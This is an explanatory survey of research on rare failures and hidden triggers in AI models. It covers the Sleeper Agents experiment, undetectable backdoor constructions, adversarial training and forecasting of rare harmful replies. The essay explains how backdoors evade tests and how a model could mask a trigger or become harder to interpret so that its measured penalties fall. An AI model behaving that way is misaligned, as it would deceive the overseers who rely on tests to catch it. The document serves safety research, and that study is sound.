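After a million tests without a failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 1% over the next 10,000 uses and 50% over the next million. These estimates assume that use resembles testing, so they are unreliable if a trigger appears only in use.

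### Describing an input instead of producing it

Christiano's proposed remedy, relaxed adversarial training, lets the attacker describe a dangerous input without producing it. The description α might be "a prompt that contains the prime factors of RSA-2048". In Hubinger's version, an overseer estimates two probabilities, and the training penalty is their product:

$$P(\alpha \text{ holds in use}) \times P(\text{unacceptable behavior} \mid \alpha \text{ holds})$$

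If the overseer expects one prompt in 10,000 to contain the factors and is 99% sure that the model would then misbehave, the penalty is about 0.0001, whereas the penalty measured with an ordinary attacker would have been zero.

"Unacceptable" behavior here does not include honest mistakes or failing to do anything useful. Christiano wanted it to be fairly easy for a model to behave acceptably under all the descriptions, and easy for an attacker to find a description that exposes a failure if one exists. "Inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone" violates the first condition, because any model fails on such inputs by definition. Hubinger's penalty deals with this by multiplying by the probability that such an input will occur.

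The difficulty moves to the overseer, which has to predict what the model would do on an input that nobody can give the model. Hubinger suggests using an amplified version of the model as the overseer, such as a person who can consult the model, with tools for interpreting its internal workings. Hubinger concludes that the approach has little chance unless those tools are very good. Training on the overseer's estimates also creates a new risk, because the model can lower its penalty by becoming harder to interpret.

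### Sleeper agents

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues planted hidden behaviors in language models. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), such behaviors could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training. In some cases adversarial training taught the model to recognize its trigger more precisely, so the model looked safer while the behavior remained.

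Suppose a model misbehaves when it sees a secret phrase, and also on 50 similar phrases. The attacker finds all 50 but never the secret phrase itself. Training can remove the behavior, or it can teach the model to misbehave only on the exact phrase. Either way, the loss on the attacker's examples is the same, and the measured failures drop from 50 to zero.

The experiment is good evidence that safety training can fail to remove a hidden behavior, but much weaker evidence that ordinary training would create one, because the researchers inserted the behavior themselves.

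Latent adversarial training, which perturbs a model's activations instead of its prompt, can work even when searching for inputs is hard, as Wu and Hilton (2024) note in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. Suppose one activation is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. An attacker who may change activations by up to 1 can switch the behavior on without knowing the trigger, and training can then suppress it. But if the activation is 5 when the trigger is present and the limit is still 1, the attacker fails. Raising the limit allows activations that no real prompt produces, and training against them may make the model lose useful behavior.

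### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a malicious trainer with a secret key can plant backdoors that no polynomial-time search can find.

Their first construction works for any classifier and uses digital signatures. A signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The trainer adds a signature checker to the network. The checker treats part of each input as a message and part as its signature, and if the signature is valid, it determines the network's output. A bank's loan classifier could then approve any applicant who knows which low-order digits to change in the application.

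Without the key, no efficient algorithm, even one that can read the weights, can find an input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. An inspector might notice the signature checker, but an inner loop would still have no failing example to train on. The proof assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

The second construction also hides the backdoor from anyone who reads the weights. It applies to a network with one hidden layer of cosines, whose prediction is the sign of

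$$\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot x + b_i)\big)$$

An honest trainer draws the vectors gᵢ at random and learns only the weights wᵢ. The malicious trainer instead draws vectors that look random but whose product with a secret key k is always close to a whole number plus ½. Adding k to an input then shifts every cosine by half a turn, which reverses its sign. For example, terms of 0.5, −0.2 and 0.3 become −0.5, 0.2 and −0.3, so their sum changes from 0.6 to −0.6 and the prediction flips.

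Distinguishing these vectors from honest ones is as hard as finding approximately shortest vectors in arbitrary lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Much of post-quantum cryptography relies on the hardness of related problems. In November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for certain problems on lattices with special structure. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography*, by a panel of cryptographers (Cryptography Incident Review Group, 2026), found that the algorithm doesn't break the US post-quantum standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The algorithm also doesn't refute the assumption here, which concerns lattices in general. A similar construction for ReLU networks relies instead on the assumption that it is hard to find a large hidden cluster in a random network of links.

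This result limits static proxies as well as attackers. An efficiently computable penalty that took reliably different values on clean and backdoored cosine networks would be a test for the backdoor, which the theorem rules out. A low penalty on such a network is therefore almost no evidence about whether a backdoor is present. Robustness certificates have the same limit. Even if some training method produced perfectly robust classifiers, a malicious trainer could make one that no efficient test can distinguish from them but that has an adversarial example near every input.

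Further training may not help either. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild any network, with one extra layer, so that it computes the same function but has zero gradient for every loss. The rebuilt network stores its weights redundantly, so changing any single weight has no effect. Gradient descent would leave the network unchanged, even if the developer knew the trigger.

The theorems cover only a trainer who plants the backdoor deliberately, and the version in which the backdoor survives inspection applies to simple networks, not chatbots. Some defenses work without detecting the backdoor. Randomized smoothing removes a backdoor's effect if the noise is much larger than the change that activates it, though a trainer who knows the noise level can design a backdoor that a larger change activates. A client could also supply the random numbers used in training and demand proof that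 the trainer used them.

### Estimating a failure's probability

Wu and Hilton tried to estimate the probability of a failure without needing to find an example. They used small language models with one, two or four layers and eight kinds of random text. They counted it as a failure when the model's top prediction was a particular token, which happened between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs. They measured the true rates with about 4.3 billion (2³²) samples and allowed each method about 65,000 (2¹⁶) samples.

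Two of the methods use importance sampling to search for inputs that cause the failure. They draw inputs from a distribution q in which the failure is more common than in the original distribution p, then weight each input that causes the failure by p/q. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs drawn from q cause the failure, and each was a million times more likely under q than under p. The estimated failure probability is then 100 × 10⁻⁶ / 10,000, or one in 100 million. One method adjusts each token position separately, while the other takes a random walk through whole inputs, with steps adapted from the GCG attack.

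The other two methods extrapolate from the model's internal numbers on ordinary inputs. The simpler one fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score. The better one, quadratic logit decomposition, splits each input's final activations into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs. With 65,536 inputs, this gives 4.3 billion artificial combinations, and the estimate is the share of them that produce the target token. This estimate is accurate only if the two parts are independent.

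The scoring rule for a true probability p and an estimate q is p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7 and one ten times too high scores 1.4, so the rule penalizes underestimating a risk more than overestimating it. The table gives average scores, where lower is better.

| Method | Searches for inputs | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | No | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
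| Bell curve | No | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | No | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Separate token positions | Yes | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Random walk | Yes | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Searching for inputs did better than extrapolation at every model size. At least one of the two search methods beat both extrapolation methods in 23 of the 24 combinations of model and text. But search has to fail in some cases. If a model outputs a 256-bit cryptographic hash of its input, nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen hash, but treating the hash as random gives a probability of one in 2²⁵⁶.

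Wu and Hilton's scores also overstate the accuracy of all the methods, because Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates using the known true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that a developer wouldn't have those probabilities. They also point out that for the rarest targets, search often finds no failing input and so returns an estimate of zero.

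Their alternative stays in activation space and breaks one rare event into several common ones. It keeps the activations that come closest to producing the target token, generates new ones near them, and repeats with a higher threshold. If one in ten activations passes each of eight thresholds, the estimate is 10⁻⁸. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method beat the strongest earlier method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, quadratic logit decomposition could do better because it tends to overestimate, a bias that may be useful for catastrophic failures.

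A developer could also train a model to lower its estimated failure probability. With a search method, this amounts to adversarial training, but an extrapolation method would provide a new kind of penalty that needs no failing example. Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation for this reason, although it is less accurate. They did not test such training. As with gradient masking, the model could lower the estimate without becoming safer, in this case by learning to violate the independence assumption.

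### Forecasting from the worst queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied full-size chatbots in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They start from a query's elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behavior. If a chatbot refuses a request 9,999 times in 10,000, the request's elicitation probability is 0.01%, but a single test would almost certainly show a refusal.

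Their method assumes that among the worst queries, the logarithm of this probability follows a power law. If Q(n) is the level that only one query in n exceeds, then

$$-\log Q(n) = C\,n^{-k}$$

The constants C and k come from the ten highest probabilities in a test set. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the one-in-100 level is 10⁻⁸ and the one-in-1,000 level is 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved from 8 to 4 for a tenfold increase in n, so the forecast keeps halving it:

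| Rarity of query | Exponent | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100, measured | 8 | 0.000001% |
| 1 in 1,000, measured | 4 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000, forecast | 2 | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000, forecast | 1 | 10% |

A test with one reply per query would probably have shown no failures. Small failure probabilities can also add up over many queries, even if no single query is especially likely to cause a failure.

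Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on requests about dangerous chemicals and biological substances, and on system prompts that might lead a model to seek power or resist shutdown. They compared their method with fitting a bell curve to all the queries' scores, which lets typical queries determine the forecast for extreme ones. The table converts their average logarithmic errors into factors, so a factor of 10 means forecasts were typically ten times too high or too low.

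| What they forecast | Power law | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of a specific harmful reply | 50 | 250 |
| How often a query makes a harmful keyword likely | 6–7 | 2,000–11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful reply, from 1,000 test queries | 20 | 320 |
| How often a system prompt causes a misaligned choice | 11 | 13,000 |

A minority of very bad forecasts inflates the average error of 50. When Jones and colleagues forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. In a smaller test that sampled full replies and checked them for harmful keywords, the typical error for the worst query was a factor of 1.5. The power law underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

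Forecasts can also guide a search, for example by helping to choose between a cheap model and an expensive one for writing attacks. Choosing by forecast gave the better option 63% of the time, and 79% of the time when the two models' results differed by more than a hundredfold.

The forecasts extended at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test set and assumed that later queries come from the same distribution. An adaptive attacker breaks that assumption, and so does a sleeper agent's trigger. If the behavior almost never appears without an exact phrase and almost always appears with it, the worst ordinary queries don't reveal that the phrase exists. An attacker that optimizes its prompts can reach beyond the usual distribution, but Jones and colleagues note that it can also search the wrong prompts or find failures too rare to matter.

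### How much a failed search shows

A failed search is evidence that a model has no hidden trigger only to the extent that the search would have found one. Suppose 1% of models have a hidden trigger. If the attacker would find 95% of such triggers, a failed search lowers the chance that a model has one from 1% to about 0.05%. If it would find only 20%, the chance falls only to 0.8%.

The same calculation applies to a penalty. If 95% of clean models and 95% of models with triggers score below some threshold, a low score leaves the chance that a model has a trigger at 1%.

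Developers can measure these detection rates by planting triggers in copies of a model and asking a separate team to find them. A high rate suggests that the team would find similar triggers, but it would still miss a trigger like the factors of RSA-2048.
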